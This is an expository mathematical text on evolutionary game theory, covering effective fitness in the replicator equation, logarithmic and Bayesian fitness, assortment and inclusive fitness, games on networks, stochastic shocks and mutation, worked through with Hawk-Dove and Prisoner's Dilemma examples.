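
Raju and Krishnaprasad (2020), in *Lie algebra structure of fitness and replicator control*, prove that as long as all strategies are in use, every smooth dynamic that keeps the shares nonnegative and adding up to one can be written as a replicator equation. They use each share's rate of change divided by the share itself as F_i. The result holds even for dynamics with inflow, and it covers models of mutation and of infectious disease.

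One of their examples is a molecule that switches at random between shapes. Suppose that it leaves shape A at rate 1 and shape B at rate 2, and let a be the probability of shape A. Then da/dt = 2 − 3a, and the construction gives

F_A = 2(1 − a)/a − 1 and F_B = a/(1 − a) − 2.

The two are equal at a = 2/3, where the probability is constant, but nothing in this system competes, copies or earns a payoff. Harper makes a similar point by comparing the replicator equation to the Price equation, an identity that biologists use to describe evolutionary change but that requires no biological assumptions.

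The objection is correct about the theorem on its own. If F is just the observed growth rate, one must know how the population moves before computing F, so the theorem adds nothing. But if a model specifies in advance how F depends on payoffs, the theorem gives the order of growth rates and the stationary states without solving the equation. The content then comes from the relation between F and the payoffs, which can preserve or change the payoffs' order.

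The same approach works when agents are more likely to meet their own type, since F is then the expected payoff under those meeting probabilities. *Mentors and Recombinators* (Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a fitness measure of this kind, the r-payoff, for agents who copy different traits from different people.

### Transforming payoffs before or after averaging

Three ways of replacing payoff give different results in the Hawk-Dove game. In this game, a Hawk earns 1 against a Hawk and 5 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 3 against a Hawk and 4 against a Dove. The table compares the three with the replicator equation, and its last column gives the expected payoffs at the mixed stationary state.

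| Effective fitness | Hawk | Dove | Stationary h | Payoffs there (Hawk, Dove) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected payoff | 5 − 4h | 4 − h | 0.333 | 3.67, 3.67 |
| Square root of expected payoff | √(5 − 4h) | √(4 − h) | 0.333 | 3.67, 3.67 |
| Mean of the square roots of payoffs | h + √5(1 − h) | √3 h + 2(1 − h) | 0.244 | 4.02, 3.76 |
| Payoffs weighted by logarithms of shares | ln h + 5 ln(1 − h) | 3 ln h + 4 ln(1 − h) | 0.618 | 2.53, 3.38 |

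Replacing expected payoff with an increasing function of it keeps the order of the payoffs at every state, so the stationary states stay the same in any game. In a two-strategy game, only the speed changes. Using the square root of payoff, for example, slows the population near h = 1/3 to about a quarter of its original speed.

If the square root applies to the payoff of each contest before averaging, the equation describes a different game, with the entries √1, √5, √3 and √4. The formula for two-strategy games then gives

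h = (√5 − 2)/((√5 − 2) + (√3 − 1)) = 0.236/0.968 ≈ 0.244.

Hawks lose share because their payoffs vary more. A Hawk earns 1 or 5 and a Dove 3 or 4, and taking square roots reduces the average of widely spread numbers more than that of close ones. Between 24.4% and 33.3% Hawks, a Hawk has the higher expected payoff but the lower growth rate, so the dynamic is not payoff monotone. Squaring each payoff has the opposite effect and raises the stationary share of Hawks to 9/17, or about 53%.

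If the function converts a material gain into fitness, as in Viossat's interpretation, whether to average or convert first depends on when the conversion takes place. If an animal has many contests in a season and its number of offspring depends on the total food, the average comes first. If a single contest decides how many offspring it has, the conversion comes first. The two orders agree in every game only if the function has the form f(u) = a + bu with b > 0.

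Applying an increasing function before or after averaging preserves strict dominance between pure strategies, because the function keeps every entry of the better row above the corresponding entry of the worse one. The two orders can give different results when the dominating strategy is a mixture. In the earlier example, an even mixture of T and B dominates M. When half of the opponents play left and half play right, M earns 4.5 on average while T and B each earn 5, so M shrinks if the square root is taken after averaging. If the square root is taken first, M grows, as it did when the opponents alternated.

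Adding a constant to every payoff also matters here, although it makes no difference in the replicator equation. Adding 100 to every Hawk-Dove payoff raises h in the third row of the table from 0.244 to 0.331, because the square root is almost linear between 101 and 105.

### Fitness built from logarithms

The last row of the table replaces the shares in the payoff formula by their logarithms:

F_i(x) = a_i1 ln x_1 + a_i2 ln x_2 + ... + a_in ln x_n.

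In Hawk-Dove, the difference F_H − F_D is ln(1 − h) − 2 ln h, where h is the share of Hawks. It is zero when 1 − h = h², which gives h ≈ 0.618. Hawks grow below this share and shrink above it, so a single population converges to 61.8% Hawks, although Doves earn 0.85 more there.

The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so rare strategies can grow very fast. When h is small, ln h decays towards zero at rate 2, so Hawks go from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 0.55 units of time, compared with a little over nine under the replicator equation. But h ln h goes to zero with h, so a strategy with a share of exactly zero stays at zero. Because ln 0 is undefined, the theorem applies here only to states with all strategies in use.

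Ay and Erb introduced this fitness function in *On a notion of linear replicator equations* (2005). They use a geometry of population states whose natural coordinates are logarithms of ratios of shares. For a suitable choice of F, the replicator equation is linear in these coordinates and can be solved explicitly. They apply the method to Manfred Eigen's hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each type helps the next copy itself.

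The Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4 shows how this works. Its rows are (−1, 2) and (0, 1), which both add up to 1. Let v = ln(h/(1 − h)) be the log-odds of Hawk. Then

dv/dt = F_H − F_D = −ln h + ln(1 − h) = −v,

so v(t) = v(0)e^(−t). A population that starts with 10% Hawks has about 31% after one unit of time and 43% after two, on the way to one half. If the rows have different totals, as in the table's version of the game, the equation for v is no longer linear.

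### Payoffs as evidence

Logarithmic fitness has a statistical interpretation. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses after an observation. Each hypothesis's new probability is its old one times its likelihood (the probability of the observation under that hypothesis), divided by the mean likelihood. Harper points out that this matches the generational replicator rule term by term, with shares as probabilities and numbers of offspring as likelihoods. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 and the observation is three times as likely under it as under its only rival, its probability rises to 0.6/1.4, or 3/7. Likewise, a type with a share of 0.2 rises to a share of 3/7 if its members each have three times as many offspring as the rest.

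In continuous time, the logarithm of x_i changes at the rate F_i − F̄. In Bayesian updating, the log-probability of a hypothesis similarly changes by the log-likelihood of each new observation minus a term common to all hypotheses. F_i can therefore represent the rate at which evidence for strategy i accumulates, but only if F_i is a log-likelihood in the model.

In October 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré worked out when this is so for two-player games with separate roles, in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*. They model an agent that plans before it acts. The list x contains the probabilities of its own options, and y is its prediction of what the other player will do. Each list follows a replicator equation in which fitness depends on the other list. The single-population Hawk-Dove calculations only illustrate the formula, because they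 use x for both lists.

Under logarithmic fitness, a strategy's payoffs can be read as counts of the opponents it has met. The Hawk row (1, 5) represents one Hawk and five Doves. If each opponent is a Hawk with probability h, a given sequence with these counts has probability h(1 − h)⁵, and the logarithm of this probability is Hawk's fitness. The Dove row (3, 4) represents three Hawks and four Doves, and a given sequence with these counts has probability h³(1 − h)⁴. The two probabilities are equal at h = 0.618. This interpretation works for every game, because the counts need not be whole numbers and adding a large enough constant to a column removes negative entries without changing the dynamics.

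Ordinary expected payoff has a Bayesian interpretation only in some games. After a constant is subtracted from each column of the payoff matrix, each strategy's payoffs must be the logarithms of predicted probabilities for the opponent's strategies. In Hawk-Dove, subtracting 3.41 from the payoffs against Hawks and 5.09 from those against Doves turns the Hawk row into the logarithms of 9% and 91%, and the Dove row into the logarithms of about 67% and 33%. Playing Hawk then corresponds to the hypothesis that 9% of opponents are Hawks, and playing Dove to the hypothesis that two thirds are. If a third of opponents are in fact Hawks, both hypotheses fit equally well on average.

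Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no Bayesian interpretation, in which each strategy assigns probabilities to the opponent's actions. A defector earns more than a cooperator against either opponent, and adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix does not change that. Defection would therefore have to assign a higher probability than cooperation does to both of the opponent's actions, which is impossible because each strategy's probabilities add up to one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent with two strategies has a Bayesian interpretation of its ordinary payoffs exactly when neither strategy weakly dominates the other, or when the two always earn the same.

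With more strategies, the absence of dominance does not guarantee a Bayesian interpretation. The condition is that some mixture of all the opponent's actions gives every strategy of the agent the same average of exp(a_ik), so payoffs are again transformed before averaging. Suppose an agent's three strategies have payoff rows (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). No strategy dominates another, and all three earn 1 against an even mixture. After exponentiation, an equal mix of the first two rows gives 4.19, 4.19 and 2.72, while the third row gives 2.72 throughout. No mixture that uses all the opponent's actions can equalize the three averages, so the agent's ordinary payoffs have no Bayesian interpretation. If the agent has more strategies than its opponent, almost all payoffs lack one.

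### Why a strictly dominant strategy disappears

Suppose that strategy i earns more than strategy j against every action k of the opponent, so all the differences a_ik − a_jk are positive. In the ordinary model, the payoff difference multiplies these by the probabilities y_k and adds them up, and the result is positive. Logarithmic fitness multiplies them by ln y_k instead. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so

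F_i − F_j = sum over k of (a_ik − a_jk) ln y_k < 0

whenever the opponent uses every action with positive probability. The dominated strategy gains on the dominant one at every such state. If i strictly dominates all the other strategies, the gap also stays above a positive minimum in size, so i dies out.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector's payoff advantages of 2 and 1 become a fitness difference of −2 ln y_C − ln y_D in favour of cooperation, which is always at least about 1.91. Defection falls from 99% to below 1% within five units of time, and both players end up cooperating. But if cooperation is the dominant strategy, as in the Harmony game, the same formula leads both players to defect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore caution against treating the Bayesian version as the better model of how agents ought to decide.

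A strategy with larger payoffs corresponds to a longer record of predicted encounters, and any particular long sequence is less probable than a short one. Higher payoffs therefore count against a strategy even when it dominates no other strategy. If both Hawk payoffs increase by 1, to 2 and 6, the ordinary stationary share of Hawks rises from 1/3 to 2/3, while the logarithmic share falls from 0.618 to 0.382.

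This effect depends on the formula using the probability of one particular sequence. Someone who knew only the counts in a record would multiply that probability by the number of possible orders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection's record of five cooperators and one defector has six possible orders, while cooperation's record of three cooperators has one. The factor therefore adds ln 6 to the fitness of defection. This is about 1.79, which is still less than 1.91. But if all payoffs are first raised by 20, the addition is about 1.98, and defection becomes the fitter strategy at some states. With the factor included, an arbitrary shift of the payoff scale can determine whether the reversal holds everywhere, so this result is specific to the formula without the factor.

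Earlier work on dominated strategies had already found reversals under other conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Lorens Imhof's result that cooperation can take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma if random shocks to defection are sufficiently larger than those to cooperation. Unlike the logarithmic reversal, this result depends on random shocks.

### Games without a dominant strategy

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues classify all games with two actions per player. If neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, a continuous deformation turns the paths under one model into the paths under the other while keeping the pure-strategy states fixed. If either player has a weakly dominant strategy and is not indifferent between the two actions, no such deformation exists. These are exactly the two-action games in which some player's ordinary payoffs have no Bayesian interpretation.

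In the games of the first group, the mixed stationary state usually moves. It is at the same point in both models only if a player's two incentives are equally large, in which case that point is one half. In the Stag Hunt, a coordination game, hunting stag pays 5 if the other player joins and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. In the ordinary model, stag does better if the probability y that the other player hunts stag is above 60%. Under logarithmic fitness, the threshold solves y² = (1 − y)³, which gives about 43%. Most starting states therefore lead to the hare equilibrium in the ordinary model and to the stag equilibrium in the logarithmic one.

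In Hawk-Dove, an anti-coordination game, two separate players move away from the mixed state under both models until one plays Hawk and the other Dove. The logarithmic state at 61.8% Hawks is stable in a single population but not with separate roles. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, under logarithmic fitness, no two-action game with separate roles has an asymptotically stable mixed state.

Cyclic games such as Matching Pennies have closed loops around the mixed state in both models, but the time a loop takes differs. Let v and w be the two players' log-odds of playing heads, and let a win pay 1 and a loss −1. Under logarithmic fitness,

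dv/dt = 2w and dw/dt = −2v.

Every path is a circle in these coordinates, and every cycle takes π (about 3.14) units of time. Under ordinary payoffs, a very small cycle takes about 6.3 units, one in which each player's probability of heads reaches 90% takes about 8.0, and one that reaches 99% takes about 12.1. This period grows without limit as cycles approach the edge, because the ordinary payoff difference, unlike the logarithmic one, has a maximum.

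Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this as a behavioural test. An observer who does not know the learner's speed cannot use the duration of a single cycle, but can compare cycles of different sizes. If all take the same time, the learner is accumulating log-evidence. The test assumes that the learner never forgets and faces no noise. Even slight forgetting would turn the cycles into spirals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave open which learning algorithms, if any, follow the logarithmic equation on average.

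## Who meets whom, and fluctuating payoffs

If agents tend to meet their own type instead of random opponents, the same payoff matrix gives different average payoffs. If payoffs fluctuate, growth can depend on their variance as well as their average. Most of the models below keep the replicator form but replace u_i with an effective fitness F_i, so a state is stationary when all strategies in use have the same F_i.

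### Agents who meet their own type

Suppose that with probability s an agent meets a user of its own strategy, and that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The number s is the assortment, and strategy i's average earnings are

F_i = s·a_ii + (1 − s)·u_i(x).

In the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk meets another Hawk with probability s + (1 − s)h and a Dove meets a Hawk with probability (1 − s)h. The two probabilities differ by s at every state. The difference in fitness is

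F_H − F_D = s(1 − 4) + (1 − s)(1 − 3h),

which is zero at

h = 1/3 − s/(1 − s).

With s = 0.1, the stationary share of Hawks falls from 33% to 22%. Hawks and Doves then both earn 3.8, compared with 3.67 under random pairing. This state is not a Nash equilibrium state of the original game, since against random opponents a Hawk would earn 4.11 and a Dove 3.78. Hawks disappear once s reaches 1/4, because a rare Hawk among Doves then meets another Hawk a quarter of the time and earns (1/4)·1 + (3/4)·5 = 4, the same as a Dove.

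Assortment is equivalent to random pairing with a different payoff matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is s·a_ii + (1 − s)·a_ij. All the earlier results for matrix games, including the folk theorem and the stability test, therefore apply to the new matrix. For s = 0.1, the Hawk row becomes 1 and 4.6, and the Dove row becomes 3.1 and 4.

Even slight assortment breaks the payoff tie that kept Bourgeois from spreading quickly in the Hawk-Dove mixture. Two Bourgeois earn 4 each, while Hawks paired with Hawks and Doves paired with Doves average only 2.5 each, so Bourgeois, when rare, grows at a rate of 1.5s instead of zero. With s = 0.1, its share doubles from 1% to 2% in about five units of time instead of 70.

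Assortment can also be negative, if agents tend to avoid their own type. With s = −0.1, the formula gives 42% Hawks. But a negative s cannot stay constant at every state, because a rare enough type would then meet itself with negative probability. For s = −0.1, this would happen when Hawks are below 9% of the population.

In a donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Against any given partner, a cooperator earns c less than a defector. Two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn 0, so

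F_C − F_D = s(b − c) − (1 − s)c = sb − c.

Cooperation grows at every population state if sb > c and shrinks at every state if sb < c. If sb = c, every state is stationary. The condition sb > c is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton derived in the 1960s for animals that help their relatives.

When sb = c, a finite population still drifts. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that when strategies have equal fitness, each one's probability of eventually taking over the whole population equals its current share. Cooperators who make up 20% of the population would therefore have a 20% chance of replacing all the defectors.

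In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators earn 3 together and defectors 1, the payoff difference between the strategies depends on the population state. Cooperation dies out if s is below 1/3 and takes over if s is above 1/2. In between, cooperators and defectors coexist, with one third cooperators at s = 0.4. Cooperation can therefore survive even though defection strictly dominates it in the original matrix. With perfect assortment, F_i = a_ii, and the strategy that earns the most against itself takes over, whatever the other entries.

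### Fitness as a conditional expectation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected assortment with decision theory in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, an agent weights the possible outcomes of an act by probabilities that do not depend on the act. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* instead uses probabilities conditional on the act. If a strategy takes the place of the act and the opponent's strategy the place of the unknown circumstances, Savage's expectation is u_i, and Jeffrey's is the average payoff under correlated pairing:

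F_i = Pr(1 | i)·a_i1 + ... + Pr(n | i)·a_in,

where Pr(j | i) is the probability that a user of i meets a user of j. The assortment formula is a special case. The general version allows any pattern of meetings that is consistent as a pairing, so that Hawks meet Doves exactly as often as Doves meet Hawks.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1, s = 1/2, and 20% of the population cooperate. A cooperator meets a cooperator with probability 0.6 and earns 0.8 on average, while a defector meets one with probability 0.1 and earns 0.3. If both met cooperators with the unconditional probability of 0.2, the cooperator would earn −0.4 on average and the defector 0.6, reversing the order.

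Philosophers disagree about which expectation should guide a choice. An agent about to play against a near-copy of itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, which favours Jeffrey's calculation. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's act does not change what the copy does, and that defecting earns c more either way. The dispute does not arise for growth rates, because they depend on what the users of a strategy actually receive. Cooperators receive more help than defectors, whether or not any of them causes its partner to cooperate. So the spread of cooperation does not show that an individual in that position would be rational to cooperate.

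Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, uses the same distinction to interpret Hamilton's theory. He defines Hamilton's correction to fitness as Jeffrey's expectation minus Savage's, which is s(a_ii − u_i) under the assortment formula. At s = 0.1 and 2/9 Hawks, the correction is −0.31 for Hawks and +0.02 for Doves, so their payoffs of 4.11 and 3.78 both become 3.8.

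Johannes Martens defends a causal reading in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*. Biologists can count the help an individual receives or the help it gives, and they usually treat the two as descriptions of one process. Martens argues that only counting the help given separates causes unambiguously, since it credits each effect to the individual that produces it. In the donation game, this credits a cooperator with sb − c whoever its partner is, so unconditional probabilities give the right answer too. However, the method requires that the effect of an act not depend on the partner's act, which is true of donations but not of Hawk-Dove.

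The conditional expectation also takes the correlation as given, which is a difficulty. Hamilton, whom Skyrms quotes, noted that altruists may meet because they are related, they recognise one another, or the gene for altruism also affects where they settle. These causes need not keep s constant as the population changes. If s depends on the state, the new fitness no longer comes from a fixed matrix, so there may be more stationary states.

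### Relatives

Hamilton's inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on its relatives' survival and reproduction as well as on its own, and weights them by relatedness. His examples were like the donation game. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, describes what happened when John Maynard Smith extended the idea to all games by adding s times the partner's payoff to an individual's own. Under this rule, the difference between the fitness of Hawks and Doves is

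(1 − s) − 3h(1 + s),

so the stationary share of Hawks would be h = (1 − s)/(3(1 + s)).

In 1979 Alan Grafen objected that this is not where the population ends up. A Hawk's relatives are more likely to be Hawks, so Hawks meet each other more often than they would by chance. Grafen's alternative, which he and others later called personal fitness, is the assortment formula. The two formulas give different stationary states:

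| Assortment s | Share of Hawks, personal fitness | Share of Hawks, adding s times the partner's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 11% |

At s = 0.5, a rare Hawk among Doves meets another Hawk half the time, so it earns (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and leaves fewer offspring than a Dove, which earns 4. The other formula gives 5 + 0.5·3 = 6.5 for a Hawk and 4 + 0.5·4 = 6 for a Dove. The Hawk's value is calculated as if all its partners were Doves, but half are Hawks.

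In general, the difference F_H − F_D under personal fitness exceeds the difference under the other formula by

s(1 − 2h)(a_HH − a_HD − a_DH + a_DD).

The last factor shows how much the effect of an agent's choice depends on its partner's choice. It is −3 in Hawk-Dove and 0 in the donation game, where the formulas agree.

Adding the partner's payoff can also give a wrong answer for clones, which always meet their own type. In an example from Skyrms, two defectors earn 2 each, two cooperators earn 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 while the cooperator earns 1. With the partner's payoff added, a defector gets 4 against a defector and 8 against a cooperator, while a cooperator gets 8 against a defector and 6 against a cooperator. These totals imply a stable mixture. But among clones, cooperators always earn 3 and defectors 2, so cooperation takes over.

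W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted Grafen's argument. Grafen had also found that adding the partner's payoff gives the correct answer if individuals inherit a probability of playing Hawk rather than a fixed strategy. An individual that plays Hawk with probability p against one that plays it with probability q earns 4 + p − q − 3pq. If nearly everyone plays Hawk with probability q, the personal fitness of a rare mutant with probability p is

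s(4 − 3p²) + (1 − s)(4 + p − q − 3pq).

No mutant does better than the rest of the population when the derivative with respect to p is zero at p = q. That gives 1 − 3q − s(1 + 3q) = 0, or q = (1 − s)/(3(1 + s)), which is the formula Grafen rejected for pure strategies.

The reason is that mutants can now differ slightly from everyone else. With s = 0.5 in an all-Dove population, a mutant that always plays Hawk earns 3, but one that plays Hawk a tenth of the time earns 4.035. Its relatives also play Hawk a tenth of the time, so when two of them meet, both play Hawk in only one contest in a hundred. The all-Dove state is therefore stable if only pure strategies are heritable, but unstable if mixed strategies are.

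This settled the arithmetic but left open which case is typical. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, asked what quantity evolved organisms behave as if they were maximizing. They studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with pure strategies in which the effect of cooperating depends on the partner. They found that the game's Nash equilibria match the outcomes of evolution when the payoff is personal fitness, but not when relatedness times the partner's payoff is added.

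Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton never meant to count the partner's whole payoff, only the part that the individual causes. They subtract what the partner would have received if the individual had behaved like everyone else. In Hawk-Dove, the subtracted amount depends only on the partner's strategy, so it is a column shift and leaves the predicted share of Hawks unchanged. Their formula agrees with evolution because they also assume that organisms can adopt every probabilistic mixture of strategies, which they expect to be close to true in many species. Under this assumption, selection is weak near equilibrium, and biologists widely accept that inclusive fitness works when selection is weak.

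Hamilton's rule can also hold exactly for pure strategies if cost and benefit are statistical averages over the current population instead of fixed payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with s = 0.4, these averages satisfy the rule with equality when one third of the population are cooperators. But the averages change with the population state, so one must know that state to apply the rule. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues write in *Inclusive Fitness* that how generally the rule applies depends on how one defines costs and benefits.

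Bergstrom shows that personal fitness also describes siblings in a sexual species, at least while a dominant mutant gene is rare. If parents are monogamous, a child with the gene has a sibling with the gene half the time, so s = 1/2. The genetics matter more when siblings have different roles, such as older and younger. A version of personal fitness predicts which populations resist mutants if one gene controls behaviour in both roles, while inclusive fitness does so if separate, unlinked genes control the two roles. With separate genes, a mutation changes behaviour in only one role, so a mutant never meets a sibling whose behaviour has changed in the same way.

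### Games on graphs

Assortment also arises without relatives or recognition if agents interact only with their neighbours and offspring settle nearby. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (2006), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak place one agent on each node of a large network where every node has the same number of neighbours, m ≥ 3. Each agent plays the game with all its neighbours. Selection is weak, so payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction.

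Because offspring settle next to their parents, neighbours come to resemble one another. Under weak selection, this clustering reaches a steady level long before the overall shares change much. Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate the level by tracking pairs of neighbours and ignoring longer-range correlations. A neighbour of a Hawk is then a Hawk with probability

h + (1 − h)/(m − 1),

which is the assortment formula with s = 1/(m − 1). However, neighbours also compete with each other for space, so this value of s does not by itself determine growth. When clustering and local competition are combined, the shares follow a replicator equation with the payoff matrix a_ij + e_ij. The correction e_ij depends on how agents replace each other.

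Under birth-death updating, the network selects an agent to reproduce with a probability that increases with its payoff, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. The correction is

e_ij = (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(m − 2).

Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness:

e_ij = ((m + 1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (m + 1)a_jj)/((m + 1)(m − 2)).

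In both cases e_ij = −e_ji, so the corrections cancel in the average payoff, and they go to zero as m grows. In Hawk-Dove the stationary share of Hawks becomes (1 + e_HD)/3, or zero if this is negative.

| Neighbours m | Share of Hawks, birth-death | Share of Hawks, death-birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 25% | 11% |
| 10 | 29% | 22% |
| no network | 33% | 33% |

In the donation game, F_C − F_D under death-birth updating has the same sign as b − mc, so cooperation grows when b/c exceeds m, the number of neighbours. Under birth-death updating, the difference is −cm/(m − 2), so cooperation always shrinks, even though cooperators cluster just as much. This is because a cooperator helps neighbours whose offspring may replace it. Under death-birth updating, agents competing for an empty place are usually two steps apart, so helping a neighbour does not help a direct competitor.

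*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) extends the approach to networks made up of communities and uses Hawk-Dove as one of its games.

### Shocks to a whole type

Payoffs may also vary from one moment to the next, for example with the weather. In *Evolutionary Dynamics with Aggregate Shocks* (1992), Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris returned to the derivation from births and added a random term to each type's growth:

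dn_i = n_i (u_i dt + σ_i dW_i).

Here W_i is a continuous random walk, and σ_i² is the variance per unit of time that the shocks add to type i's growth. Every user of a strategy experiences the same shock, so the shocks do not average out even in an infinite population.

Shocks that are equally likely to be good or bad can still change a share on average. Suppose that a type makes up half the population and its numbers are multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, while the other type's numbers stay the same. Its share becomes 60% or 33%, an average of less than half. If the type is rare, the two changes in its share nearly cancel. The expected change in a share therefore follows the replicator equation with effective fitness

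F_i = u_i − σ_i² x_i.

But the expected change does not determine which strategies survive. The type above has an average growth factor of 1, but after one good and one bad period its numbers are down to 0.75 of what they were. Repeated shocks thus reduce a type's long-run growth rate by σ_i²/2, and ln(x_i/x_j) changes at the average rate

(u_i − σ_i²/2) − (u_j − σ_j²/2).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns at most 2 more than a cooperator. If σ_D² exceeds σ_C² by more than 4, the right-hand side is negative at every state, and defection dies out. This explains Imhof's result that shocks can let cooperation take over.

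### Shocks to the payoff matrix

In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) let the payoff matrix fluctuate. In each period, one random number shifts all the payoffs, some more than others, and then a single agent adopts another's strategy. The probability that it copies a user of strategy i is proportional to the fitness of i's users, where fitness is exp(wπ), π is the payoff and w is a small selection strength. Because only one agent changes strategy per shock, the shocks average out in a large population, and the dynamics follow an ordinary differential equation with no random term.

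Let σ_i be the size of the shock to strategy i's payoff, multiplied by √w, and let σ̄ be the average of the σ_i, weighted by the shares. Apart from a constant factor in speed, the shares follow the replicator equation with

F_i = u_i + (σ_i − σ̄)²/2.

With two strategies, the difference in fitness is u_1 − u_2 + (1/2 − x_1)(σ_1 − σ_2)², so fluctuations help whichever strategy is rarer. The chance of copying a strategy depends on its fitness relative to the average. If a shock triples a rare strategy's relative fitness, the rate at which it is copied rises by twice its usual value, but if a shock cuts its relative fitness to a third, the rate falls by only two thirds of that value. When the common strategy gets a favourable shock, the average rises too, so its relative fitness increases little.

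One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 8 while the cooperator earns −1. Each shock is proportional to the payoff it changes, so that σ_ij = k·a_ij, and x is the share of cooperators. Setting the two fitnesses equal gives

k²(1/2 − x)(1 + 6x) = 1.

The left side is at most 2k²/3, so no mixture is stationary until k exceeds about 1.22. Between 1.22 and 1.41, there are two stationary mixtures. The one with more cooperators is stable, and so is the all-defector state. Above 1.41, the all-defector state is unstable, and every population with both strategies converges to a mixture with more than a third cooperators. When w = 0.1 and k = 1.41, the standard deviation of each payoff is about 4.5 times the size of the payoff.

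In Hawk-Dove with shocks proportional to payoffs, h = 1/3 is always stationary, because Hawks and Doves then have equal payoffs and equal shocks. If k is above about 6.9, two more mixtures are stationary. At k² = 60, they have 38% and 45% Hawks. The mixtures with 33% and 45% Hawks are stable, and the one with 38% is unstable. Including the all-Hawk and all-Dove states, there are then five stationary states, while a fixed payoff matrix with two strategies allows at most three, unless every state is stationary. In bad rock-paper-scissors, Wang and colleagues find that fluctuations can produce a cycle that attracts nearby populations, which is also impossible with three strategies and fixed payoffs.

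These effects depend on how payoffs become fitness and how agents copy each other. If fitness is linear in payoff instead of exponential, shocks that affect only Hawks lower F_H − F_D by σ_H²h, the same correction as in Fudenberg and Harris's model. Wang and colleagues find no effect if agents decide whether to switch by comparing their own payoff with one other agent's. A shock that favours Hawks then increases switching to Hawk by about as much as the opposite shock reduces it, so the two cancel.

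### Stationarity under persistent noise

In Fudenberg and Harris's model the shocks continue forever, so a mixed population never stays at one state. Only states in which everyone uses the same strategy are strictly stationary, because a shock to the only type present cannot change its share. For mixed populations, one can instead look for the state where the expected change is zero or for the long-run average state, and the two can differ.

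Suppose that only Hawks experience shocks, with σ_H² = 1. The expected change in h is zero when 1 − 3h − h = 0, at 25% Hawks. If neither type dies out, the long-run average rate of change of ln(h/(1 − h)) must be zero. The average value of h then satisfies 1 − 3h − 1/2 = 0, which gives 1/6, or about 17% Hawks. If σ_H² were above 2, Hawks would die out even though they have a higher expected payoff than Doves when rare.

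A stationary distribution gives the proportion of time that the population spends near each state in the long run. If Hawks and Doves experience independent shocks with the same variance σ², the distribution of h has a density proportional to

h^(1/σ² − 1) · (1 − h)^(2/σ² − 1).

The mean of h is 1/3 for every σ. With σ² = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.085, so the population usually stays fairly close to the old stationary state. With σ² = 1, the density is highest at h = 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at h = 1, so the most common states have very few Hawks.

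If the deterministic equation has several stable states, noise can also select among them. Avrachenkov and Borkar trace this idea to Dean Foster and Peyton Young in *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2018). Foster and Young added noise that could move the population from any stable state to any other, and studied the stationary distribution as the noise shrank to zero. The states that keep a positive probability in this limit are called stochastically stable. The probability of some stable states of the replicator equation falls to zero, because the population leaves them more easily than it returns.

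A state that is not stochastically stable may still matter in practice. Avrachenkov and Borkar call such states metastable, by analogy with water that stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. When the noise is small, a population can stay near a metastable state far longer than any period of interest. With somewhat more noise, it stays near one stable state for a while and then moves abruptly to another.

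The Hawk-Dove mixture has a similar status in a finite population. Chance will eventually eliminate one of the two strategies, and without mutation the lost strategy cannot come back. But Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size.

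## Mutation and exploration: when absent strategies can appear

Under the replicator equation, an all-Dove population never acquires a Hawk, because agents only inherit or copy strategies already in use. Hawks can appear if offspring sometimes differ from their parents, or if agents sometimes try a strategy for reasons other than seeing it used. Agents can also introduce absent strategies by combining traits from several others, but the inflow described below doesn't require this.

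### Mutation between Hawks and Doves

Suppose that each agent switches to the other strategy at rate m, whatever the payoffs. Doves turn into Hawks at the rate m(1 − h) and Hawks turn into Doves at the rate mh, so

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 3h) + m(1 − 2h).

In an all-Dove population the Hawk share now rises at rate m, and in an all-Hawk population it falls at rate m, so neither pure state is stationary. One stationary state remains, and for m = 0.1 it is at about 37.0% Hawks. The cubic equation's two other solutions are not possible shares, because one is negative and the other is above 1.

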